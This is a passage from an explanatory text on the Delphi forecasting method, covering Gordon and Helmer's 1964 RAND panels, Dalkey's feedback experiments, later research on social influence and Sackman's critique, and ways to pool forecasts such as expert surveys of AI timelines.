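In one case, Gordon and Helmer compared the same people's answers over time. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the panel on the prevention of war estimated the chance of another major war within 10 years. Among those who answered both times, nobody raised their estimate, and the typical person cut it by a fifth. This comparison avoids the problem of changing membership, but Gordon and Helmer credited the drop to events in the intervening seven months, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Panel members also had two months between rounds, enough time to learn from the newspapers as well as from each other.

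### How much the panels converged

For questions that Gordon and Helmer asked more than once, the final quartile range was typically about five-eighths of the first. If the middle half of a panel's answers first spanned 24 years, for example, it would end up spanning about 15. The science, space and weapons panels had similar ratios of 0.60, 0.63 and 0.61. The automation panel converged least, with a ratio of 0.73.

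These figures probably overstate what the exchange of views achieved. Gordon and Helmer did not ask again about items that had split the panel badly and seemed unimportant, and they admitted they could not guess whether opinions on those would have converged. They mostly repeated items on which a small group had disagreed. When only 10 or so people answer, some of their disagreement is due to chance, and a second set of answers will tend to be less scattered even if nobody has read anything in between.

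One automation item shows how much wording can affect answers. The second questionnaire asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile was "never". In the third, Gordon and Helmer asked instead about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests" and scores above 150. The median was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the fourth, they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median became 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. They presented this as a success for clear wording, and the last question is certainly clearer. But the change between the second and third rounds was hardly convergence, because the panel was answering a much easier question.

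Some disagreements remained after the final round. The space panel agreed that rocket fuel would be made on the Moon, but its final quartiles for the date were 1980 and 2020. Gordon and Helmer left open whether their panels had converged more, or more sensibly, than a face-to-face group would have. They also conceded that knowing the range of the group's answers still put some pressure on members to conform, in "the milder form of anonymous social pressure".

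The final answers showed two regularities that are still useful for comparison. The first is that disagreement grew in proportion to how far away the event was expected to be. On average, the quartile range was about as long as the wait until the median date, and the median lay a third of the way through the range. If the median is *x* years away, the quartiles are therefore about ⅔*x* and 1⅔*x* years away. For an event expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, the quartiles would be 1988 and 2024. If a panel in 2026 followed the same pattern and its median was 2036, its quartiles would be about 2033 and 2043.

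In the 1964 study, the wait until the median 90% year was typically 1.8 times the wait until the median 50% year. For example, if the experts gave an event a 50% chance of happening within 10 years, they typically gave it a 90% chance of happening within 18. The ratio was 2.5 among the AI researchers who named years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023, so the 1964 experts were more confident that an event would happen soon after its 50% year.

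### The faults Gordon and Helmer found

Gordon and Helmer spent several pages on the weaknesses of their procedure. They thought the panel's membership had changed partly because the two-month gaps between rounds gave people time to lose interest, and they suggested one-month gaps and some form of contract with each participant. They also thought that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", had been ambiguous. In several cases they had asked for the date of something that was bound to happen gradually. One respondent also complained that people who agreed about all the technology could still be at opposite ends of the range because they had read the question differently.

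They also worried about competence. Each panel's questions covered too wide a field for anyone to be expert in all of it, and the volunteers from other panels made this worse. Another respondent preferred one expert's opinion to that of several "diluted by a multitude of incompetent guessers". Gordon and Helmer considered letting people leave blanks, but leaned towards having everybody answer and rate their own competence on each question, as Brown's population panel later did. They warned that people might apply ratings such as "fairly competent" and "expert" differently.

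The median drew criticism because it gives little weight to a lone dissenter who may turn out to be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that in a proper Delphi a dissenter is overruled only after failing to persuade the others. They admitted that their own study had not met this standard, because they had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind minority views, had given the panels too little chance to criticise those reasons, and had dropped some items too early.

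One panel member argued that an honest probability was logically circular because a forecast can change what it forecasts. If experts announce that a technology is coming soon, investors may fund it and make the forecast true. Gordon and Helmer answered mathematically. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the event will happen if the panel announces a probability of *x*. The panel then needs a value for which *f*(*x*) = *x*, so that the event's probability matches the announcement. Suppose that *f*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.5*x* for a dinner robot by 2030. Announcing 20% would make the true probability 30%, but announcing 40% would make it 0.2 + 0.2, or 40%, which matches. If *f* has no sudden jumps, at least one value always satisfies *f*(*x*) = *x*. This solves the logical problem, but panel members can still shade their answers to encourage a technology or prevent a disaster, and Gordon and Helmer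 accepted that this was a real danger.

### The automation panel's dates against events

The automation panel's final chart listed 25 developments in order of median date. Gordon and Helmer stated only some of the dates in the text, but readers can estimate the others to within a few years from their positions on the chart. For instance, the translator falls between an air traffic system dated 1974 and automatic decisions by management dated 1979.

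| Development | Median 50% year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic language translator with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | Rough translation in the 1970s, fluent translation from about 2016 |
| Automation of office work and services that displaces 25% of the work force | Between 1974 and 1979 | Gradual change over decades, with no such loss of jobs in the 1970s |
| Widespread robot services, such as refuse collection and housework | Between 1979 and 1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners common by the 2010s, but no general household robot |
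| Machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | Machines that can read and answer a whole test from about 2023 |
| Automated highways and adaptive car autopilots | Between 1990 and 2010 | No network of automated highways; driverless taxis open to the public in one US city from 2020 |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 | Implants that let paralysed people control a computer from 2004 |

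*Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967) gives the same order. Helmer sorted developments by how likely they were to be part of the world of 2000. He called automated translation virtually certain, and highly intelligent machines working with scientists and engineers very probable. He considered fully automated highways and the link between brain and computer less probable, but gave them "a good chance".

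People count the translation forecast as a success more often than any other. In a handbook chapter written more than 40 years later, Gordon listed it among the forecasts that were "on target", together with organ transplants and oral contraceptives. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective for RAND, also counted it as having come true. Neither compared the predicted date with the actual one. The European Commission began using a translation program in the mid-1970s, when the panel expected, but its output needed heavy correction. The panel's forecast specified correct grammar, which computers could not reliably manage until Google and others switched to neural networks in about 2016. By that standard, the panel was right about the event but about 40 years too early.

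Whether the office forecast came true depends on what "displacement" means. If it means that people lost their jobs and nobody replaced them, the forecast failed, because total employment in the United States rose from about 69 million in 1964 to nearly 99 million in 1979. If it means that machines took over much of the work of typists and filing clerks, the forecast came true at some point in the following decades, but no one can say in which year. Bauman credited the panels because robots have eliminated some jobs, which is a far weaker claim than the displacement of 25% of the work force.

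The car item combines two developments, automated highways and adaptive autopilots, which need separate dates. Engineers have demonstrated automated highways, but no country has built a network of them. Car makers have sold cruise control that adapts to the traffic ahead since the 1990s, and a generous judge could count that as an adaptive autopilot and call the forecast correct. Someone who pictured a car that drives itself anywhere would say the forecast has not yet come true.

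The IQ item is by far the best worded of the six, and the panel's answer of 1990 was clearly wrong. No program had scored above 150 on an IQ test by then, or even by 2000, the panel's upper quartile. Before the 2020s, some programs could solve one type of puzzle, but none could read an ordinary test and work through its verbal questions and its diagrams. Large language models that accept images can now do this. The exact year in which one scored above 150 is still debatable, because the tests were designed for people and the questions may have been in a model's training data.

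The panel's forecasts were more accurate for tasks that only required a machine to store and find information. It expected automated searches of legal information between 1974 and 1979, and the legal database Lexis opened to American lawyers in 1973. Its serious errors were mostly about abilities people find easy, such as understanding a sentence or tidying a room.

We should expect a few developments to arrive after the year by which the panels thought them 50% likely, but the size of the misses is more damaging. The panels usually put the 90% year 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year. For the IQ machine, whose 50% year was 26 years away, that ratio gives a 90% year of about 2011. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the results encouraged overconfidence. Their descriptions of the world in 1984 and 2000 mostly listed developments with earlier median dates and said that they "will" exist, although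 the panels had given many of them little more than an even chance.

### Convergence and accuracy

A facilitator can calculate convergence on the day the last questionnaire comes back, but has to wait for the outcomes to measure accuracy, which takes decades for most AI timelines. Both can be measured for the 1964 study, and greater convergence did not reliably go with greater accuracy.

In the third round, the quartile range for the IQ machine ran from 1985 to 2025, which included the years when such machines appeared. In the fourth, it narrowed by more than half, to 1984 to 2000, and no longer included them. The median also moved slightly further from the truth, from 1995 to 1990, so the forecast became less accurate as the panel came closer to agreement. The forecast for personality drugs became more accurate, if Prozac counts as one. The antidepressant went on sale in the United States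 in 1988 and was soon a household name, which would make the final range of 1980 to 2000 right and the earlier median of 2050 badly wrong.

The world population forecast can be checked without arguing about definitions. The population panel's median for 2000 was about 5.1 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. The panel's first and last forecasts hardly differed, although its membership had changed a good deal in between.

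Panel members can agree on a wrong date if they start from the same mistaken belief. Open Philanthropy (2016) placed the peak of hype about AI between 1956 and 1973, though it added that people often exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. The 1964 study falls in the middle of that period, and one respondent wrote of a feeling among scientists that "hardly anything is beyond us". Feedback does little to correct this kind of shared error. It can correct a member who has overlooked something the others know, but if nobody on the panel doubts that machines will soon understand language, the feedback won't include any reasons to doubt it.

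The answers also depended on who was asked. The science panel and the automation panel were both asked, in the same words, when a direct link between brain and computer would extend human intelligence. Their median answers were 2020 and 2010. That ten-year difference is small compared with their quartile ranges, which ran from 1990 to "never" and from 1985 to 2600, but a reader who saw only one median might easily take it for the expert view. Gordon later warned that one Delphi panel's results do not even predict another's. Neither date is easy to judge right or wrong, because the implants tested since 2004 restore abilities that patients have lost, and it is a stretch to say that they extend anyone's intelligence.

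Agreement between separate groups may mean little. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a RAND critique that recommended dropping the conventional method until somebody had validated it, described an informal test with classes of about a dozen graduate students. Each student ordered the automation panel's events by when they expected them to happen, without any feedback. The typical correlation with the panel's order was about 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. Sackman took this as a sign that the panel's expertise had added nothing. That goes too far, because a correlation of 0.70 leaves plenty of room for disagreement, and the students answered some six years later, when they knew more. They also gave no dates, so they could have matched the panel's order perfectly and still expected every event 30 years later than the panel did. The test does suggest that much of the panel's order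 was common knowledge among educated people, and both groups could have been wrong in the same way.

None of this shows whether the rounds made the forecasts better or worse overall. To test that, a researcher would have to ask the same people the same questions before and after feedback, and know the right answers. Dalkey set up such experiments at RAND in 1968.

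## Whether feedback makes a group more accurate

In his 1968 experiments, Dalkey replaced experts with university students and forecasts with factual questions, such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make sensible guesses. Dalkey could look the answers up, so he could check immediately whether a group's median was closer to the truth after feedback than before. Many researchers have since varied this design, and most of their experiments test part of a single argument for why feedback should help.

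### The argument for feedback

1. Some members of a panel have more accurate answers than others.
2. Members with less accurate answers tend to be less sure of them.
3. People who are less sure of an answer change it more when they see what the others think.
4. The more accurate members therefore mostly stay put while the others move towards them, and the group's answer moves towards the truth.

Dalkey called people who keep their first answer "holdouts" and people who change it "swingers". Suppose ten students predict when the dinner robot will arrive. Five are holdouts, with an average answer of 2032, and five are swingers, with an average of 2044, so the class average is 2038. After seeing the class average, each swinger moves halfway towards it. The swingers' average becomes 2041 and the class average becomes 2036.5.

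In general, let *h* be the share of the panel that holds out, *H* the holdouts' average and *M* the whole panel's average. If the swingers move a fraction *w* of the way towards *M*, the new average is *M* + *hw*(*H* − *M*). Feedback therefore moves the average towards the holdouts' whether or not they are right. Here the class's average has moved a quarter (½ × ½) of the six years that separated it from the holdouts' average. The forecast is now a year and a half more accurate if the robot arrives in 2032, and a year and a half less accurate if it arrives in 2044.

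This arithmetic doesn't apply to the median, which most facilitators use for dates. Suppose five answers are 2028, 2030, 2034, 2044 and 2060. If everyone moves halfway to the median, they become 2031, 2032, 2034, 2039 and 2047. The answers are much closer together, but the median is still 2034. As Dalkey pointed out, the median can move only if some members cross it, and wanting to agree with the others gives nobody a reason to cross it. Members who do cross it must have learned something or reconsidered their answer.

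### Where the argument can fail

The holdouts may be confident and wrong. Dalkey asked students to rate their own confidence or competence, and the ratings were a poor guide to individual accuracy. The correlation between ratings and accuracy varied from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups. In every experiment, the students who rated themselves highest were, as a subgroup, no more accurate than the whole group.

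In Dalkey's data, the students who kept their answers, known as holdouts, had given more accurate first answers than those who changed theirs. Rowe and Wright saw the same pattern in a 1996 experiment but found no sign that holdouts were more confident, though Scheibe and colleagues had found such a link in 1975. Distance from the median may explain why accurate people hold out, if confidence doesn't. The chance that one of Dalkey's students would change an answer rose almost in proportion to its distance from the median, up to a point. The people nearest the median had the least reason to move, and they are also the most accurate when the median is roughly right. If the median is badly wrong, most holdouts are people whose answers were close to it and therefore also wrong.

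Members may also change their forecasts only because they dislike disagreeing with the group. If a lone dissenter is right and does this, the group loses its best forecast. Anonymity can hide which forecast is the professor's, but members still see the group's median and may feel pressure to move toward it. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, a review of research on group forecasts, Wright and Rowe conclude that a change of opinion is most likely to be appropriate when the group's members differ from each other and the minority's view is protected.

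A misleading first median can do the most damage, because every member sees it. Sackman illustrated this with an experiment that McGregor published in 1938. McGregor asked 246 people to predict the membership of the Communist Party of the United States in the following year. With no information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. He then gave the same people membership figures for the past five years that were five times too large, and the range shrank to between 160,000 and 180,000. A separate group of 376 people saw the correct figures and mostly answered between 33,000 and 38,000, so the misled group had converged on a number about five times too high.

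Sackman thought this was roughly similar to a second round of Delphi. The similarity is loose, because McGregor's subjects believed they were reading a factual record, which it made sense to rely on. A median of other people's guesses deserves less trust. But members who have no idea of the answer may still treat the median like a factual record, particularly if the facilitator has told them the panel is made up of experts.

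### Repetition or feedback

Dalkey's main experiments used 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. Each group typically answered 20 questions, saw the median and quartiles of its own answers, and answered again. First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. To find out whether asking twice was enough to improve accuracy, Dalkey also had two groups answer a second time without feedback. The table counts the questions on which each group's median became more or less accurate.

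| Between the first and second answers | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the main groups, with feedback | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| One group after a day, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Its comparison group, with feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Another group after half an hour, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |

When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time, and no group had more losses than gains. This is the best-known evidence for Delphi, but Dalkey himself described the improvement as small. The answers converged far more than they gained in accuracy. For a given spread of answers, the median was further from the truth in the second round than in the first. A narrow quartile range after feedback therefore deserves less confidence than an equally narrow one before it. When a group's first median was already very accurate, any change was likely to make it worse.

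Imitation did not fully explain how students changed their answers, though. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the right answer changed their answers more. Dalkey compared this to two forces, a strong pull from the median and a weak one from the right answer. He could not explain the weak pull, but suggested that the group had some information that its first answers did not reflect.

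The comparison with groups that got no feedback is less clear than the table makes it look. Both of those groups later received feedback before a third round. One then improved on nine questions and got worse on five, but the other improved on six and got worse on six. Dalkey wrote that both showed definite improvement, which is hard to reconcile with his figures. Chance matters a great deal with so few questions. A fair coin tossed 14 times will land heads at least nine times in about one out of every five attempts.

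An earlier RAND experiment had the opposite result. In his talk in *Long Range Forecasting Methodology*, Dalkey described 23 people who answered 20 questions with feedback and 11 who reconsidered their answers without it. The two groups were equally accurate in the second round, but feedback brought the answers closer together. The second-round quartile range fell inside the first-round range on all 20 questions for the group with feedback, and on only 13 for the group without it.

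In 1984, Parenté and colleagues separated the effect of repeated questioning from that of feedback. Rowe and Wright cite their work and a 1982 experiment by Boje and Murnighan as evidence that feedback may add nothing to repetition and may even make forecasts less accurate. Parenté and colleagues also found that forecasts of *when* an event would happen improved over the rounds, but forecasts of *whether* it would happen did not. Many questions about AI dates involve both kinds of forecast, because respondents may allow for the possibility that the event never happens.

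Sniezek ran a more realistic test in *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989). Existing work groups forecast real sales by several methods, after each member had made a forecast alone. Delphi improved on the average of those initial forecasts, but one of the two largest improvements came in Delphi's first round, before anyone had seen feedback. Being asked again, privately and as part of a formal exercise, seems to have helped more than seeing the other members' answers.

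### Delphi against averages and meetings

Supporters of Delphi often cite the tally of results in Rowe and Wright's review of the experiments, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi beat a simple average of independent answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

The 12 wins are weaker evidence than they sound. In their later chapter, Rowe and Wright listed five studies with statistically significant gains, and two of those may be analyses of the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that could be due to chance. The remaining two had mixed results. Parenté and colleagues found a gain on "when" but not on "whether". In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, panels of computing staff and naval personnel each became more accurate over the rounds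 in their own field and less accurate outside it. Counting wins also gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. And where researchers compared a panel's last round with its first, any improvement from repetition is counted as an effect of feedback.

Some experiments found that groups became less accurate after feedback. Gustafson and colleagues (1973) found that Delphi groups ended up less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items. In Boje and Murnighan's experiment, the panels got worse on three of four items. These experiments were small, as were most of those in which accuracy improved.

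Dalkey's evidence on meetings is suggestive at best. He split ten graduate students into two groups of five, and each group answered half of the questions by discussion and half by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and the discussions seven times, a difference that is not statistically significant. In another experiment, 23 students answered alone, saw the medians and quartiles, answered again, and then talked in groups of two or three. Feedback improved eight medians and worsened four. The discussion that followed improved nine and worsened eight, so it was hardly worth the time.

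Graefe and Armstrong (2010) ran a larger and fairer comparison in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method. Nearly all groups had four to six members. Each group estimated ten percentages. For example, they were told that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or over in 1900 and asked to estimate the share in 2000. The Delphi groups answered in two rounds, using software that showed every member's estimate, confidence range and comments between rounds. Graefe and Armstrong paid a bonus to the most accurate groups and, in the prediction markets, to the most successful traders.

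The Delphi groups were wrong by an average of 5.62 percentage points, compared with 5.92 for nominal groups, 7.07 for markets and 7.21 for meetings. Overall, the differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. On individual questions, Delphi beat meetings twice and never lost to them, while markets never won and lost three times. Delphi was the only method that did significantly better than a plain average of its members' first estimates, but the gain was modest.

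The meetings probably benefited because the students had no bosses to defer to and because they all knew much the same things, which left them little to learn from each other by any method. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to do better when each member knows something different. That is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't test it.

Meetings and nominal groups were more popular with the students than Delphi, whose members reported the most disagreement. Yet the Delphi members were the most confident in their group's answers, and those who had met face to face were the least confident. A facilitator who chooses a method by how much participants enjoyed it may well choose the wrong one.

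### Numbers alone or reasons as well

A participant who hears a good argument can move their estimate to the other side of the group's median, so sharing reasons should be more likely to improve the group's answer than sharing numbers alone.

Dalkey found that sharing reasons made no detectable difference to a group's accuracy. He had one group give reasons for answers outside the quartiles, showed its members a summary, and compared them with a group that saw only numbers. He cautioned that these reasons were only more opinions, and that "hard information" might have a different effect. The participants were students guessing figures such as the number of telephones in Africa, so they had little basis for arguing with each other.

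In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared second rounds with no feedback, with means and medians, and with reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most in the groups that saw reasons. Their members changed their forecasts less readily than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. Those who saw only averages, or nothing, made larger changes, but their new forecasts were no better than their old ones. Best had reported in 1974 that giving reasons along with averages could work better than giving averages alone.

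Bolger and Wright (2011) drew on social psychology to reach a similar view in *Improving the Delphi process*. They argued that people give weight to the size of a majority and to how confident others sound, though neither is a reliable sign of being right. They wanted facilitators to direct members' attention to the quality of the arguments. Sharing reasons doesn't entirely remove the risk that members will follow the majority, since a summary with seven arguments for an early date and one for a late date still shows which side is larger.

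These results support Rowe and Wright's advice to collect reasons from every member, including those whose forecasts fall in the middle. Two people may both write 2035, one because she expects cheap robot hands and the other because he expects better simulators. If only members with extreme forecasts give reasons, nobody learns that these two agree for different reasons. Rowe and Wright called the advice tentative because nobody had directly compared collecting reasons from everyone with collecting them only from members with extreme forecasts.

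Facilitators can still use the evidence on numerical feedback to improve how they present it. Dalkey suggested telling each member only how their answer ranked in the group, so that nobody would have a median to aim at. He also tried asking for three estimates instead of one: a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the true value was lower. In a group of 30 students who answered this way, the median of the middle estimates improved on ten questions after feedback and got worse on only one, the best result in the series. The experiment had no comparison group, but a similar one that did produced results in the same direction. A facilitator asking about AI dates would want several points on a probability curve anyway.

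More rounds do not always improve accuracy. In one of Dalkey's experiments, the second of four rounds was the most accurate. Brockhoff (1975) found that accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while Erffmeyer and colleagues (1986) found that it rose until the fourth. Once members have shared what they know, further rounds mostly add pressure to agree.

### Experiments on social influence

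Psychologists and network scientists have studied the same process without calling it Delphi. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between answers, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's estimates. Both kinds of feedback brought the answers closer together but didn't make the group's average much more accurate. The truth more often lay near the edge of the range of answers or outside it, yet the students became more confident.

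Becker and colleagues (2017) reached a more hopeful result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. After giving a first answer, most participants saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own twice. The group's average became more accurate when everyone had the same number of connections. When one person was connected to everybody, the average moved towards that person's answer, whether or not this made it more accurate. People with less accurate first answers also revised them more, as the argument for Delphi requires.

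Navajas and colleagues (2018) tested open discussion on a much larger scale in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. At a live event, 5,180 people wrote answers to questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five, talked, and agreed on an answer where they could. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers.

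The experiments conflict less than their titles do. Lorenz and colleagues showed mainly that feedback narrows the spread of answers, while Becker and colleagues showed that the average can improve as the spread shrinks. Dalkey had already seen both effects in the same data. Whether the average improves depends largely on who has influence. It improves when everyone's answer counts equally and the least accurate people move most, but if one person's answer reaches everybody, the result depends on that person. Delphi gives each member's number equal weight in the summary, so it most resembles the networks in which everyone had the same number of connections. However, a facilitator can give one eloquent member more influence by quoting them at length.

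The small groups in the study by Navajas and colleagues also talked separately, so a mistake in one group couldn't spread to the others, and averaging could still cancel it. An ordinary Delphi shows everyone the same summary, so a misleading summary would push all their estimates in the same direction. Splitting a panel of 20 into four groups that never see each other's answers would keep some of that protection, though each member would hear fewer arguments.

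### Sackman's attack and the replies

Long before these experiments, Sackman had argued that agreement in a Delphi was "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". In his view, members felt pressure to conform to the median, and by the third or fourth round even stubborn ones gave in so that nobody would have to answer another questionnaire. He also argued that printing the median next to an item changes the item, so comparing the two rounds means comparing answers to different questions. The first complaint has held up well, but the second is less convincing because a Delphi is supposed to find out what people think once they know more.

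Sackman also thought panel members answered too fast. He timed himself on a 207-item questionnaire about home communications and took 65 minutes, or 19 seconds per item, and said he had no confidence in the results. He criticized vague one-sentence descriptions of complex events too, comparing them to inkblots onto which respondents project whatever they like. Gordon and Helmer had already admitted that many of their own questions were ambiguous.

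When Dalkey varied the time allowed for each question, students were most accurate with about 30 seconds and less accurate with one or two minutes. This doesn't justify 19-second forecasts. Dalkey warned that the best time for predicting a technological date could be quite different, since a student can recall everything she knows about African telephones in half a minute but may need an hour to read about robot hands.

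Sackman also charged that experts often answered no differently from laypeople. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, gathered studies that support him. In one, 26 specialists and 25 housewives gave remarkably similar forecasts of communications services in the home. In others, Welty gave 192 engineering students, and then 43 sociology students, a questionnaire that 58 senior scientists and administrators had already answered, and found no significant differences. OBrien concluded that research did not support relying on experts alone. But most of these studies, like Sackman's own test with graduate students, measured agreement rather than accuracy.

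Sackman's report drew fierce replies, and in 1975 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* gave an entire issue to them. Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost wholly on misconception, but OBrien records that he accepted many criticisms of Delphi as justified and called for much more research. Another commentator, Twiss, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be dismissed entirely, partly because RAND had published them.

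Sackman argued more convincingly for testing Delphi than for replacing it. He had examined about 150 studies and described his view that most Delphi results were unreliable as "suggested, but not proven". Yet he wanted facilitators to switch to questionnaire techniques that he called "demonstrably superior". Those techniques had been shown to work for measuring attitudes and abilities. A questionnaire can meet every professional standard for that purpose and still produce a poor forecast of when a dinner robot will arrive, because answers can be consistent but wrong. The later experiments provided some of the evidence he wanted by comparing Delphi with averages and meetings on questions with known answers. OBrien, writing before most of them, judged that Delphi's validity had still not been established after 25 years.

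### From almanac questions to distant dates

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers somebody already knew. Students guessing how many telephones Africa had can combine bits of knowledge about its population, wealth and cities. When a group forecasts the date of an invention, the decisive information may not exist yet. Members can share what they know about present obstacles, but nobody can tell the others how long an unsolved problem will take. Their estimates are therefore likely to move toward the truth even more weakly than Dalkey detected, while still moving toward the median.

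Dalkey thought the difference might not matter much. He mentioned other experiments with short-range predictions in which answers spread and converged in much the same way, but wanted more controlled tests to confirm this. Rowe and Wright worried that laboratory studies, which use laypeople, trivial questions and limited feedback, may underestimate how well a proper Delphi works with experts who have real arguments to exchange.

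The few comparisons that involve actual forecasts have mixed results. Campbell (1966) had business-minded graduate students predict 16 economic indicators a short time ahead. Those using Delphi were more accurate on 13 of them, and those free to use any method were more accurate on two. Sackman objected that the Delphi forecasts were not clearly better than extending recent trends. He also cited a 1970 study by Farquhar in which Delphi did much worse than face-to-face groups at estimating the staff needed for software projects. In Brockhoff's experiment, Delphi was more accurate than discussion on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, so results from almanac questions may not carry over to forecasting. Rowe and Wright note that the forecasts may just have been harder.

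Very few forecasts made several decades ahead have been checked. Japan's government has run large Delphi surveys on science and technology since 1971. When it later asked experts to review the early surveys, they judged that roughly two-thirds of the topics had come true at least in part. Ono and Wedemeyer (1994) asked experts how the forecasts in a 1976 Delphi about communications in Hawaii had turned out, and concluded that they had been reasonably good. In *A case study of long-term Delphi accuracy*, Parenté and Anderson-Parenté (2011) also reached a favourable verdict, but they examined only one old study.

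Sackman had already objected to checks that rely on experts' later judgment, because they only compare one set of opinions with another. Experts can be generous when deciding whether a topic has been "partly" realised. The share of topics that came true also depends heavily on which topics the organisers chose, since more modest improvements than breakthroughs will come true. An event can also happen decades after its forecast date, as accurate machine translation did.

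The long-term follow-ups compare only final forecasts with events. Even if every forecast proved correct, the follow-ups could not show whether the accuracy came from the feedback rounds or from what members knew before the first round.

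## Turning many answers into one forecast

After the last round, the facilitator has to turn the panel's answers into one forecast, and different methods can produce quite different dates from the same answers. Suppose another class of nine gives these 50% years for the dinner robot: 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040, 2060 and "never". The student who wrote "never" thinks the chance won't reach 50% by any year, but she may still think there is a 30% chance that the robot will arrive one day.

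### The median year and what it hides

The median is the fifth answer, 2032. To find it, the facilitator only has to place "never" after all the years, but to find the mean she has to replace "never" with a number. If she uses 2100, the mean is 2042, and if she uses 2200, it is 2053. The choice between these numbers is arbitrary, but it moves the mean by 11 years. Leaving out the student who answered "never" gives a mean of 2035, but then the forecast ignores the most sceptical person in the class.

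Leaving out the "never" answers doesn't make the mean reliable in real surveys either, because some people name very distant years. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and reposted their report as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The median 50% year for human-level AI was 2040 and the mean was 2081, even though the mean excluded the seven people who ticked "never". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the American public when AI would have subjective experiences. Both groups gave a median 50% year of 2050, but the researchers' mean was 2101 and the public's was 2179. Judging by the means alone, the public looks 78 years more sceptical, but a statistical test found no significant difference between the two groups' forecasts.

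Because the median resists extreme answers, it can hide large differences in opinion. It would still be 2032 if all four students with later dates had written "never", although the class's views would be very different. The median can also depend on one person. If four students answer about 2030 and four answer about 2060, the ninth student's answer can move the median from one date to the other.

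Subtracting one median from another can mislead too. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked people for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of expert-level AI, and the year by which they saw a 50% chance of the world "getting crazy", for example through mass unemployment. The medians were about one year apart, but when the organiser compared each person's two answers, the typical gap was about three years.

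Six of the nine students named 2035 or an earlier year, so six put the chance by 2035 at 50% or more. That share is not the class's probability, just as the share of votes for a LEAP scenario was not a probability. To find the class's probability, the facilitator has to ask each student for a probability and pool the answers.

### Three ways to pool probabilities

Suppose the student who answered 2027 gives the robot a 90% chance by the end of 2035, the one who answered 2040 gives it 40%, and the one who answered "never" gives it 5%. The simplest pool is the mean:

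*P* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* = (5% + 40% + 90%) / 3 = 45%

The median is 40%. The third method, the geometric mean of odds, first turns each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 90% becomes 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, and the other two become 0.667 and 0.053. The facilitator multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) = (0.053 × 0.667 × 9)^(1/3) = 0.681

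*P* = *O* / (1 + *O*) = 40.5%

The conversion to odds is necessary because the geometric means of probabilities may not add up to 100%. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *aggregating forecasts* imagines that Alice gives an 80% chance of rain and Bob gives 99%. The geometric means of their probabilities are 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which total 93.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, corresponds to a 95.2% chance of rain.

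Here the three methods nearly agree, but they can give very different results when someone is almost certain. One commenter on the forum poll put the chance of AGI by 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. The table shows the results if the sceptical student is equally sure about the dinner robot, or rules it out completely.

| Chances by 2035 | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
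| 5%, 40%, 90% | 45% | 40% | 40.5% |
| 0.01%, 40%, 90% | 43% | 40% | 8% |
| 0%, 40%, 90% | 43% | 40% | 0% |

The mean is the right way to combine the forecasts if one of the three students has the correct probability and the facilitator doesn't know which one. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts with a similar case, in which one expert gives 1% and another gives 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If one engineer thinks a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another puts it at one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds gives about one in a million, but crossing would still be unsafe because the first engineer may well be right.

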